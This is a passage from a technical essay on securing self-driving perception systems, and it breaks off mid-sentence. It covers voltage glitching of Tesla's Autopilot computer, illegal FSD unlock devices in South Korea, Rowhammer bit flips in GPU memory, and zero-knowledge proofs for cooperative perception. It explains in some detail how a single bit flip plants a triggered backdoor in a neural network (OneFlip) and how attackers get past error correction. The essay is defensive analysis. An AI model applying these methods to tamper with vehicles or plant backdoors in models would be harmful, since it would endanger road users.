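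Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with ‘Elon Mode,’ Access Critical Data* reports that the tools cost about €600, and The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* reports that the team bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer. According to Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, the team aimed to replace Autopilot's hardened version of Linux with a recovery version that allows remote login. To do this, the team had to make several changes to the board without making it electrically unstable. So although the tools are inexpensive, an attacker needs the computer itself, time alone with it and considerable skill.

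The team shared its findings with Tesla, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Neither the abstract nor the team's later slides mention a reply from the company. Those slides, *Glitching AP4* by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, cover Hardware 4, the newer Autopilot computer Tesla introduced in 2023. Much the same attack worked on it, and the team found no new protection against the attack. This shows that the weakness affects more than one design. It doesn't show that Tesla ignored the warning, because the company had designed Hardware 4 before the Hamburg talk.

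### How a drop in voltage skips a check

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. If the voltage drops for an instant, its transistors switch more slowly, and a signal may not arrive before the next step begins. The chip can then store a wrong value or misread an instruction. Werling described this effect in the same team's attack on Tesla's infotainment computer, saying the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code" (Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*).

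In a simplified start-up check, the processor tests whether the program's signature is valid, stops if it isn't, and otherwise starts the program. If a glitch makes the processor skip the instruction to stop, it starts an altered program even though it correctly found the signature invalid.

A stronger signature therefore doesn't help, because the attacker hasn't forged one. Even a post-quantum algorithm would depend on the processor acting correctly on the result of the check. Secure boot also relies on each program to check the next, so altered software that gets past an early check can approve any software that loads after it.

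On the single Hardware 4 chip that Kühnapfel and colleagues measured, 292 of 60,083 glitch attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success took about six seconds on average once the board was ready.

A chip designer can slow the attack by repeating the check. If the attacker needed an independent success against each of two checks, the average would rise to 206², or about 42,000 attempts, which would take 21 minutes at the same rate. Three checks would take about three days. But repeated checks may not fail independently, and somebody who owns the board can wait three days. A sensor that detects the voltage drop and resets the chip would also help.

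### From one circuit board to a fleet

Reading a computer's data, changing its behaviour and impersonating it are separate consequences, and the evidence for them differs.

| Consequence | What the team showed | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reading models and data | It could extract code, user data and, on Hardware 4, the key that decrypts the model's weights | Somebody could use the weights to design attacks on other cars |
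| Running altered software | It had root access on a board in the laboratory | A modified perception model could control a car on the road |
| Sending false reports | It extracted the key that identifies one computer to Tesla's servers | The servers would accept a forged report of what the car is running |

The press accounts disagree about whether the team altered the software. SoS-VO reports that the team activated a hidden "Elon mode", while Aussiedlerbote reports only that the team found it. Either way, the team was working on a board from a scrapped car. An attacker would also have to make the change last. VicOne's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching* reports that the infotainment attack required repeating the glitch at every restart, although changed settings could persist even if the firmware was not altered.

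The extracted key matters most for attestation. Anyone with a copy could connect to Tesla's servers from another computer and pose as that car. If the car also used this key to sign attestation reports, the attacker could report the approved detector while running another one. The key was exposed because Autopilot's security processor keeps it in working memory while signing. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that the chip's root key seemed safe, and they recommend hardware key slots, which let software use a key without reading it.

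A key slot prevents copying of the signing key, but an attacker who controls the security processor may still be able to make it sign a false report. A better design would derive the key from both a chip secret and the hash of the loaded software. Altered software would then get a different key, and its reports would fail verification. To forge a valid report, the attacker would have to disturb the hashing as well as the software's signature check.

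Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot* reports that the researchers assume every Tesla is vulnerable. The shared design makes this a reasonable inference, but the team tested only a few boards. Even if every car has the flaw, it doesn't let someone attack them all at once, because each computer has its own identity key and there is no reason for the car to contain the private key that signs Tesla's updates. If preparing each board took a day, altering 200 cars would take 200 days of skilled work and access to every car.

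The larger risk to a fleet is that an attacker could use what they learn from one board against other cars of the same type, which run much the same code and weights. The attacker could find a software flaw that can be exploited over the internet, or design a sticker that the detector misreads. The Berlin team didn't demonstrate such an attack.

### Full Self-Driving where it isn't approved

Owners who want a locked feature can use much simpler methods. In South Korea, owners may use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) only in the US-built Model S, Model X and Cybertruck, because a trade agreement exempts these cars from Korean safety certification. Most Teslas there come from China and don't qualify. The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* reports that 4,292 of 180,684 cars are eligible.

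On 31 March 2026, the transport ministry said that Tesla Korea had reported a software vulnerability linked to attempts to activate FSD with unofficial devices. The ministry regards activating FSD this way as unlawful modification of software that could affect safety, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,600 (DigitalToday). By 28 April, the authorities had recorded 85 attempts. These involved at most about one in 2,000 of the ineligible Teslas, though other attempts probably went undetected.

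In October, Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026). Some had bought a device abroad, and others had built one from open-source code. Prosecutors have yet to decide on the cases.

The reports indicate that the owners changed a permission, not a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, the devices connect to the CAN bus and bypass a regional lock on a computer Tesla fits to every car. The detector may be exactly the one Tesla released. If so, a hash of its weights would match the reference value, and an attestation report that covered only the model would not reveal the bypass.

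The manifest would also have to list the enabled functions and the country where the car may use them. Even this could fail if the device works by sending false messages over the network, as in Peri and Wool's camera attack, because the computer would be unaltered and its stored files would all be correct. Authenticating the messages that grant permission would be the more direct remedy.

The safety argument against the owners is less clear than the legal one. *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (IT之家, 2026) reports a police warning that a feature activated this way might misread road conditions or act against the driver's intentions. Yet a US-built Model S may legally use FSD on the same street. The legal difference between the cars is their certification, and nobody has published a comparison of how well FSD works in each. Still, approval of one configuration is weak evidence that another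 is safe, and Tesla never tested the external device that these owners connected to the bus.

Permission to use a function can also change while the software stays the same. The Dutch vehicle authority gave FSD (Supervised) a provisional national approval on 10 April 2026, and Finland's authority was still assessing it in June (Traficom (2026)). A verifier in Europe would need an up-to-date list of approved functions for each country.

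Tesla remotely disabled features in response to the devices. Teslarati quotes a notice telling owners that their car "has detected an unauthorized third-party device" and that some driver-assistance functions were off. Some owners who had paid for FSD reported permanent bans. Electrek reported that Tesla also emailed owners to say they were "100% liable for any accident that occurs" while using a device, although such an email doesn't settle who is legally liable.

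The Korean ministry said attempts fell sharply in April after the remote blocking, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. Industry officials told The Investor that the blocking updates had limited effect, and privacy law restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars.

### The dispute over locked software

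Manufacturers and regulators have good reasons to lock software that brakes or steers. Pedestrians can't consent to an owner's experiments, and safety test results apply only to the configuration tested. Thieves can also exploit access left open for owners, a point Tesla made when it called the activation devices a cybersecurity threat.

Owners reply that they bought the car and often the feature. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Regulation Is the Issue* describes a lawsuit by Korean buyers who paid for an FSD option that their cars couldn't use. Tesla answered that regulation was the only obstacle and that it had never promised a date. The buyers have a fair complaint about the money, but a refund would settle it without putting an unapproved function on the road.

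Owners and researchers also have reasons for access that don't involve driving. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) lists curiosity, replacing the car's software and unlocking features such as heated seats. Unlocking heated seats without paying costs the manufacturer money but doesn't affect the perception model.

Independent workshops need access for repairs, but they cannot fit a working replacement camera if only the manufacturer can install its pre-shared key. The manufacturer could keep the keys secret and still let any qualified workshop request a pairing, provided the system recorded the repair and required calibration.

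Crash investigators have the strongest case for access to the computer's data. In a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash that ended in a $243 million ruling, Tesla said that data about the crash could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers gave a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents to a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the key data within minutes, marked for deletion. The copy also confirmed that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened, according to the Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *hacker accesses crash data against tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). If the court could have obtained the data only from Tesla, it would have had to accept that the data was missing.

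The Berlin team gives the same reason for its work, and warns in its slides that "the window for 3rd party analysis is closing" as manufacturers improve their security. Trusted perception needs encrypted storage and well-protected keys, but these protections keep out a victim's lawyer as well as thieves.

However, an investigator only needs to read the data, so a car could export signed crash recordings to the owner or a court without giving anyone the root access needed to change the software. The deleted video on the Berlin team's board shows why such exports need limits, without which a car's next owner could see where the previous owner had been. Regulators who require locks should therefore also require a lawful way to read crash data without the manufacturer's cooperation.

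### openpilot as the open alternative

comma.ai's openpilot takes the opposite approach. Anyone can read its source code, and owners can install modified versions, so a researcher doesn't need to glitch a chip to find out how it works. A separate microcontroller limits the steering and braking commands that reach the car. This resembles the small monitor in *Certified Control*, although an owner can change the microcontroller's program too.

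This openness lets outsiders examine every published version of openpilot, but they may not know which one a particular car was running. Two cars with the same comma.ai device may have different detectors, steering limits and rules for checking that the driver is paying attention. This uncertainty was the problem after the fatal crash in Louisiana. With Tesla, outsiders can usually learn the version number but can't examine the program.

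### Reporting a change without forbidding it

Attestation could narrow this gap, because measured boot makes a record of altered software but doesn't block it. An openpilot device could lock only the first code that runs at startup and the key that signs the device's reports, leaving everything else open to the owner. Some owners would object even to that, but they could still install any software they wanted.

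A hash identifies a modified version only if somebody has published it. If an owner changes one threshold at home, the report contains an unknown hash, and the verifier can't tell a harmless edit from one that disables braking. Owners could register the compiled files and source code before driving.

Some suspects in the Korean cases had exchanged advice on how to avoid leaving records in the car, IT之家 reports, which is one way to hide a change. If owners can choose whether their cars send reports, the modified cars will not send any. A periodic inspection through the diagnostic port would work better. The report needs only hashes and the list of active functions, and leaving out trips and video should also reduce the privacy problem.

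This would catch an owner who plugs in a bought device, provided that the report covered permissions and the car authenticated its internal messages. It would not reliably catch somebody who had extracted the signing key. That is tolerable for a yearly inspection, since few owners will have a laboratory extract the key, but in a criminal case the court should hear evidence about the hardware as well as the signature.

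Reports would also let a regulator compare the crash rates of modified and unmodified cars, though slowly. Suppose 200 modified cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, and unmodified cars crash once per million kilometres. The modified cars would average three crashes a year if they were no more dangerous than unmodified cars, and six if they were twice as dangerous. But even if they were no more dangerous, they would have six or more crashes in about one year in twelve by chance, so a regulator would need several years of data or many more cars.

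Any change to the software that brakes and steers on public roads should need approval before use, because a report that identifies the faulty detector after a crash comes too late to protect the pedestrian. The report should be used to verify that approval. Reporting alone is enough on a test track, and for functions that can't affect how the car moves.

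## Bit flips that change a model after it has been checked

A start-up check verifies the model only at the moment the check runs. Suppose the driving computer hashes the model's weights at eight in the morning, and the car then drives until noon. At 30 frames a second, the network processes 432,000 frames using the copy of the weights in working memory. If one bit of that copy changes at nine, the file in storage still has the right hash, but the car processes the last 324,000 frames with a different model.

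Turning off the power also erases the evidence of a bit flip, because working memory loses its contents and the next start loads a clean copy of the model from storage. After a crash, an investigator could find the approved weights and a valid attestation report even though the network had missed a pedestrian because of a changed weight.

### How repeated reading flips a bit

Working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any bit in it. The charge leaks away, so the chip recharges every row many times a second. Repeatedly opening one row disturbs the rows near it and can flip a bit there before the next recharge. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The attacker only reads their own program's memory, so restricting where each program can write doesn't prevent the attack.

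*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a separate graphics card (GPU), an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The memory recharges each row every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row in that time. A built-in defence tracks frequently opened rows and recharges their neighbours early, but it appears to track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of the chip). The researchers therefore opened 24 rows in rotation, which still allowed about 16,000 openings of each row between recharges.

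The team tested four memory banks for 30 hours each and found eight bits that flip. The same tests produced no flips on an A100 server card or a laptop's RTX 3080. None of the three GPUs is an automotive computer.

The attacker must also get the victim's weights into a weak cell. In the experiment, the attacker's program ran on the same card as the victim's. It reserved a large block of memory, then released the part containing the weak cell. The victim's program received that part when it loaded its model. Error correction was turned off in the card's memory.

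### One flip in a 16-bit weight

The networks in the experiment stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction f. The value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1,024).

A weight of 0.5 has the exponent field 01110, or 14, which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the field's top bit gives 11110, or 30, and changes the weight to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The same flip multiplies almost any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536. A flip in the fraction has far less effect, as flips in four of the card's weak cells show for ResNet-50, an image classifier that classified 80.26% of pictures correctly before the attack.

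| Weak cell | Bit it flips | What 0.5 would become | Accuracy after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Top bit of the exponent | 32,768 | 0.08% |
| D3 | Top bit of the exponent | 32,768 | 0.02% |
| B2 | A middle bit of the fraction | 0.53125 | 80.24% |
| B1 | Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50049 | 80.24% |

One corrupted weight can ruin the whole network because each neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs, most of them small. If a bit flip raises a weight to 32,768, its product can be far larger than the others. With an input of 2, the product exceeds 65,504, the largest number that half-precision floating point can hold.

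These accuracies are the lowest from 50 attempts, and in each attempt the team moved the model so that the weak cell held a different weight. With cell D1, eight attempts were enough for the five networks to lose, on average, more than 99% of their original accuracy. The attacker didn't need to know any of the weights.

Many networks in cars use 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent. With the scale of 0.02 from the earlier compilation example, flipping the top bit of 17 gives −111, so the weight changes from 0.34 to −2.22. A single flip like this is much less likely to destroy the network than a flip in an exponent, but a few well-chosen flips can. *DRAM-Profiler* (2024) reports that five flips can reduce the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-34 from 73.1% to 0%.

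### Stronger attacks and the memory in cars

Later attacks have produced far more than eight flips in five days of hammering. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) opened the rows nearest the target more often than the decoy rows that divert the defence. This raised the count on the A6000 from about 16 flips per gigabyte to 114,000. Three related cards also had tens or hundreds of thousands of flips per gigabyte. The team found none on the newer GDDR6 cards it tested, or on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory.

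None of these experiments used a car's driving computer. Such computers commonly use LPDDR, a low-power type of memory that laboratory tests suggest is vulnerable. In tests cited in the GPUHammer study, bits flipped after a memory row was opened 139,000 times in DDR3, an older type of PC memory, but after only 4,800 times in LPDDR4. An attack on a car might still fail, because the result also depends on the temperature, the individual chip and its built-in defence.

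The risk grows as a car ages, because it may keep the same memory for 15 years while attacks improve. An attack on DDR5, the current type of PC memory, flipped bits on all 15 chips tested, which dated from 2021 to 2024, and manufacturers can't update the memory already in use (The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025)). A carmaker should therefore run Rowhammer attacks on its own driving computer before approving it, and repeat the test as new methods appear.

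### OneFlip and the hidden trigger

A network that is right 0.02% of the time produces nonsense in nearly every frame, so the car has a good chance of detecting the fault and switching the network off. An attacker who wants to cause one particular mistake would rather keep the network working normally otherwise.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng et al., 2025) presents OneFlip, an attack of this kind that plants a backdoor by flipping one bit. The backdoor makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. As an example of what a backdoor can do, the paper shows speed-limit signs that a network reads as stop signs.

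The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker picks a weight in the network's last layer that connects a neuron to the desired wrong answer. If the weight is 0.75 in 32-bit floating point, its exponent is 01111110. Flipping the last of those bits doubles the weight to 1.5.
2. Using about a thousand ordinary pictures, the attacker computes a faint pattern that makes this neuron respond very strongly.
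3. The attacker flips the bit in the running computer and then shows it a picture with the pattern.

In the team's example, the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10. The neuron's contribution to the score for the wrong answer is its output times the weight.

| Picture | Neuron's output | Contribution before the flip | Contribution after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
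| With the trigger | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |

On an ordinary picture, the flip adds 0.075 to the score, which rarely changes the answer. With the trigger, it adds 7.5.

Flipping the bit lowered the network's accuracy on a set of German traffic signs by 0.16 percentage points from 90.85%. The trigger then produced the chosen answer in 99.35% of pictures, compared with 4.57% without the flip. Across all four image sets in the study, accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 points and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. OneFlip is for full-precision networks, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a similar attack on networks with low-precision weights.

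The team added its triggers to the pictures digitally, and the traffic sign images were only 32 × 32 pixels. Using a sticker on a real sign would be considerably harder because it would have to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The networks also ran on desktop PCs, and the weak cells were in ordinary PC memory.

*ROBBIN* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that only about 0.05% of memory cells can flip and their positions differ from device to device. An attacker who needs one exact bit may have no weak cell in the right place. But OneFlip can choose among many weights. The traffic-sign network had at least 27 candidates for each wrong answer. The team found 11,660 cells on two PCs that flip from 0 to 1, as the attack requires. If each PC had half of them, at random positions in memory pages of 4 kilobytes, a given candidate would have about a 16% chance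 of a match. The chance that at least one of 27 has a match is then

1 − 0.84²⁷ = 99%.

So a single PC would probably have a usable cell if most of the candidates work with a trigger. The attacker would still have to map each car's weak cells separately, which makes this a poor way to attack a fleet.

Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because the attacker needs a copy of the weights and a program running on the same machine. The Berlin team's work on Tesla's computer shows that somebody with one scrapped board can get the weights. Running a program on the victim's car is harder. An attacker who already had full control of the driving computer could overwrite the weights directly, so Rowhammer is mainly useful to an attacker who controls a less privileged program, such as an entertainment app on the same chip.

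### Why an accuracy test misses the flip

The traffic-sign test set has about 12,000 pictures, so a drop in accuracy of 0.16 percentage points means about 19 more errors. If engineers drew a new test set of the same size, chance would typically move the score by about 0.26 points, so they couldn't tell the altered network from the original by its score.

A larger set of ordinary test pictures couldn't rule out this failure, because almost none of them would contain the trigger. The attacker computed that pattern for one neuron, and only the attacker knows it.

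### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. On workstation cards like the A6000, the usual arrangement is thought to add eight check bits to every 16 bytes. These let the memory correct one flip in that unit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere in the unit, and the memory then changes the wrong bit without reporting an error.

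This is enough to stop both GPUHammer and OneFlip as the teams ran them, since each needs only one flip. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. These overheads are reasonable for a braking function. A 10% slowdown would raise the Aachen team's detector from 24.4 to 26.8 milliseconds per frame, still within the 33 milliseconds between frames.

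GPUThor shows that ECC alone isn't sufficient. With ECC off, it recorded roughly 189,000 flips in 16 banks on four cards. In 387 cases two flips fell within the same 16-byte unit, and in two cases three did. ECC would have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but an attacker can search for the exceptions. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it, which would switch off perception in a moving car.

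The team also used multiple flips to gain full control of the host computer despite ECC. NVIDIA has since revised its advice, according to OSG (2026), a network for shared research computing. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but says it should not be treated as a complete fix. Operators should also restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can access, monitor memory errors and review who shares the card.

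### Keeping other programs away from the weights

Rowhammer works only on nearby rows, so a model is much safer if no untrusted program uses the same bank of memory. Some server cards can give each user separate memory channels, which prevents the attack in GPUHammer. In a car, the simplest way to separate memory is to put perception and entertainment on different chips, each with its own memory.

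The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes cloud operators as the users most at risk, because strangers run programs on the same GPUs. A driving computer that runs only the carmaker's software is at less risk. The risk grows if the carmaker moves games or third-party apps onto that computer to save money. In that case, it should at least keep those apps off the GPU that runs the detector.

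Isolation also has to cover the GPU's page tables, which determine where each program's memory is. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the GPUBreach attack corrupted these tables to access all of the GPU's memory, and then took over the host through bugs in NVIDIA's driver. After that, the attacker can read and change the model directly.

### Hashing the weights during the drive

The car can also repeat the start-up check while it is moving. Re-hashing 4 GB every 10 seconds means reading

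4 / 10 = 0.4 GB per second,

or a fifth of the hashing capacity in the earlier start-up example. If each block of weights has its own hash, the car finds a lasting flip after at most 10 seconds. At 30 metres per second, it travels up to 300 metres in that time, and 150 metres on average. With one hash for the whole model, the delay can reach 20 seconds, because a flip just behind the reading position doesn't affect the result until the end of the next pass. At the slower rate in the attestation example, one block per frame, the car would travel four kilometres between checks of the same block.

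Li and colleagues fairly object that an attacker can flip a bit between checks, since a car can pass a sign with a trigger well within 300 metres. But the attacker can't easily undo the flip before the next check, because each weak cell on the A6000 flipped in only one direction and further hammering wouldn't restore the bit. Repeated hashing can't prevent a short attack, but it can end a longer one and leave a record for an investigator if the car saves the result.

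As at start-up, the hash must cover the copy of the weights in the GPU's memory, but hashing only the weights would miss changes to the code. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, changing one branch in a mathematical library in GPU memory reduced accuracy from 80% to 0%. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a single flip in code could evade the known defences, which mostly protect the model. The repeated check should therefore also cover the compiled engine and the runtime library listed in the manifest.

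Even then, the camera frame, the values passed between layers and the final list of objects change many times a second, so they have no reference hash. A bit flip in any of them can corrupt the result for that frame while every hash check still passes.

### Checks inside each layer

Checking weights as the network uses them leaves almost no time for a bit to flip between the check and the use. *SANAI* (2026) describes a circuit that does this for 8-bit weights. For each block of 16 weights, it computes 14 check bits that depend on a secret key and stores them in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. The circuit detects any single bit flip and adds about 0.4% to the area of the AI accelerator. The evidence so far comes from a small image classifier. Replacing the lowest bits changes the model slightly, so engineers would have to run the safety tests with the check bits already in place.

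Software can do a similar check with sums. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 1 by two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs are 7 and 19, which add up to 26. The computer also stores the column sums of the weights, 4 and 6, and calculates 4 × 5 + 6 × 1, which is 26 as well. If a flip changes the weight 4 to 68, the outputs become 7 and 83. Their sum is 90, which doesn't match the 26 from the column sums. For a layer with 512 rows, the check adds one row of multiplication, or about 0.2% more.

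With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the two sums differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 would miss OneFlip's change of 0.075 on an ordinary picture, but it would catch the difference of 7.5 on a picture with the trigger.

*BARE-AI* (2026) also uses signatures for each layer while the network runs, and reports detecting up to 98% of attacks on vision models. This is a useful addition for a car without special circuits, but it is weaker than an exact check on the weights because it misses at least one attack in 50.

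### Test pictures with known answers

The car can regularly run a stored picture through the network and compare the output with the one recorded during validation. It should compare the raw scores, because an altered network would usually still give the right answer for an ordinary picture, but OneFlip's extra 0.075 would change the score. Earlier research found that a finished program on NVIDIA hardware normally gives identical results each time, so the car could require an exact match.

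Running the model on one known picture a second would take 2.4% of the computing time at the Aachen detector's speed. This check also tests the code and the arithmetic circuits, which a hash of the weights can't do. But it can miss a changed weight, because if a neuron outputs zero for a picture, changing the weight that follows it has no effect on the score. Engineers would need a set of pictures that activates every neuron, and a set of 300 would take five minutes at one a second. Hashing finds a changed weight sooner, so known pictures are better as a second check than as a replacement for hashing.

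### What functional safety already covers

Cosmic rays and failing memory cells also flip bits, without any attacker. Carmakers have long had to handle such faults under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical systems in cars. All About Circuits reports that Micron sells LPDDR5 memory for cars qualified to ASIL D, the standard's highest level. A safety-critical computer is therefore likely to have error correction, regular self-tests and some way to continue or stop safely after a fault.

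These measures work whatever caused the flip, so a carmaker that has implemented them properly already has a good defence against a single-bit attack. But qualifying memory for random faults doesn't show how well it withstands deliberate hammering.

Random faults differ from attacks mainly in that safety engineers can estimate how often random faults coincide. A 4 GB memory has 250 million units of 16 bytes, so a second random flip has a one in 250 million chance of hitting the same unit as the first. An attacker instead hammers the same rows until two neighbouring weak cells fail together. GPUThor found 306 such pairs in just four banks of the most vulnerable card it tested.

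Random-fault analysis also doesn't account for an attacker choosing when and where the error appears. A cosmic ray could double the same weight that OneFlip doubles, but there would be no attacker to put the matching trigger on a road sign. An estimate of average harm would be the same for both flips, although only the attacker's is likely to cause a crash.

A second computer can detect the wrong answer if it keeps its own copy of the weights in separate memory, because the attacker would need a suitable weak cell in both memories. Two programs that read the same altered weights would produce the same wrong answer.

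Safety software can repair a flip by reloading the affected block from storage. But if errors keep occurring in the same rows, or increase whenever a particular app is running, somebody may be hammering the memory, and the car should report the pattern to the manufacturer's security team. The car should also read the error counter often, because on the cards in the GPUThor study the counter became unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors.

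## Hermes' Seal and proofs about a vehicle's perception

Other cars on the road may also need evidence about what a car has perceived. Suppose a cyclist approaches a junction from behind a building. A car on the side street can detect the cyclist and broadcast the position by radio, so a car on the main road can brake before its own cameras detect the cyclist. Engineers call this cooperative perception. The receiving car may have had no earlier contact with the sender and can't inspect its software. The sender's manufacturer doesn't want to publish the model or the camera images.

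In *Hermes' Seal*, Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each broadcast. The proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The team comes from the US standards agency NIST, Michigan Technological University and Southern Illinois University Edwardsville.

### The authority, the vehicle and the receiver

An authority, such as the US regulator NHTSA, first writes the rule that a broadcast must satisfy. It turns the rule into a circuit (here, a fixed list of additions and multiplications) and generates two keys from it. Vehicles get the proving key, and anyone can have the verification key.

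The vehicle runs its perception software as usual and then feeds the results into the circuit. Some inputs are public, such as the type of object, and others are private, such as the detection score and the vehicle's speed. This kind of circuit works only with whole numbers, so the vehicle first multiplies each value by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100, a score of 0.75 becomes 75.

The vehicle broadcasts a commitment along with the proof and the public inputs. The commitment is a hash of the private values and a 128-bit secret number, and it fixes the private values without revealing them. If the hash didn't include the secret number, an eavesdropper could try plausible combinations of speed and position until one produced the same hash. After a crash, the authority can demand the private values and the secret number and recompute the hash, so the vehicle can't substitute different values.

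The vehicle also signs the message. The signature covers the commitment, hashes of the proof and the circuit, a timestamp and a nonce. A receiver rejects a message that is too old or whose nonce it has already seen, which stops an outsider from replaying an earlier broadcast. However, Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest vehicle can prepare a message in advance and sign it with a future timestamp. A random challenge from each receiver would prevent this, but it would require the two-way exchange that broadcasting is meant to avoid.

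The receiver checks the signature and then the proof. If both are valid, it passes the information to its planning software.

### How a Groth16 proof works

The team uses Groth16, a method from 2016 whose proofs take up about 128 bytes however large the circuit is. A small example shows the idea. Suppose the circuit contains two multiplications, 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The vehicle chooses three polynomials for the left factors, the right factors and the products:

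A(x) = 6x − 3, B(x) = 4 − x, C(x) = 9x.

At x = 1 they give 3, 3 and 9, and at x = 2 they give 9, 2 and 18. If both multiplications are correct, A(x)B(x) − C(x) is zero at 1 and at 2, so some polynomial H(x) satisfies

A(x)B(x) − C(x) = H(x)(x − 1)(x − 2).

Here H(x) is −6. If the vehicle claims that 9 × 2 = 19, C(x) becomes 10x − 1. The left side is no longer zero at x = 2, so no such polynomial H(x) exists.

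A circuit with a million multiplications also leads to a single equation of this kind, and the receiver tests it at only one point, τ. The keys contain τ in a disguised form that the vehicle and the receiver can calculate with but not read. Random numbers mask the vehicle's polynomials, so the proof doesn't reveal the private values.

Anyone who knows τ can cheat. If τ is 5, the false claim makes the left side −76, and (5 − 1)(5 − 2) is 12. The cheat can use the number −76/12 in place of H(5) without having a polynomial H, and the receiver can't detect the difference. The authority must therefore destroy τ and the other secret values after generating the keys. Cryptographers call the key generation a trusted setup and the secret values toxic waste. Several organisations could generate the keys together, so that none of them could forge proofs alone.

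The keys also work for only one circuit, so every change to the rule requires a new setup. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Hash-based methods avoid both the secret setup and this weakness, but their proofs are larger.

### Safe distance to a stop sign

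In the first of the team's two case studies, a vehicle proves that it is far enough from a stop sign to stop in time. It also broadcasts the sign's location, which gives a car behind it on a winding road early notice of the sign. The safe distance is

d = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction of the road (0.75 for asphalt) and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 13.41 m/s, or 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, this gives

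13.41 + 12.22 = 25.6 metres.

On a computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4070 graphics card, the vehicle's part of the work took 8 milliseconds, with 3 spent calculating the witness (every value in the circuit) and 5 producing the proof. Verification took 1 millisecond. Without the graphics card, the three steps took 7, 11 and 3 milliseconds. Both totals fit into the 33 milliseconds between camera frames, although a car's computer would be running the detector at the same time. This is good evidence that a vehicle can prove a small rule in real time.

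### Gaps in the stop-sign circuit

The proof is fast because it covers very little. Hasan and colleagues give the safety rule as both a logical condition and a circuit, but the two don't match. The condition requires that the vehicle has detected the sign and is far enough away, but the circuit also returns SAFE whenever the vehicle has not detected the sign.

| Sign detected | Far enough away | Result of the condition | Result of the circuit |
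|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No | Yes | Unsafe | Safe |
| No | No | Unsafe | Safe |

If the threshold is 0.75 and the detector scores the sign at 0.4, a vehicle travelling at full speed five metres from the sign can prove that it is safe. A vehicle with mud on its camera could do so at every stop sign in the city. This may be only an error in the printed version, and requiring both conditions would correct it.

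A bigger problem is that both the required distance and the actual distance are public inputs, and the circuit only compares them, which any receiver could do without a proof. A proof would be useful if it showed that the required distance followed from the private speed and the actual distance from the private position. According to the paper's text, the circuit encodes the stopping formula, but the printed circuit doesn't calculate it. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s needs about 91 metres to stop, but at 30 metres from the sign it could enter 25.6 as the required distance and obtain a valid proof that it is safe. The circuit also doesn't check the sign's location.

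Publishing the distances also gives away what the proof is supposed to hide. Anyone who knows the reaction time and the friction can solve the formula for the speed:

v = μg(√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t).

For 25.6 metres, this gives 13.4 m/s. The distance to a known sign on a known road also reveals roughly where the vehicle is.

A better circuit would keep both distances private and calculate them from the speed and position in the commitment. Hasan and colleagues note that division is awkward in such circuits, but it is easy to avoid here by multiplying everything by 2μg, or about 14.7. The test for an actual distance D is then

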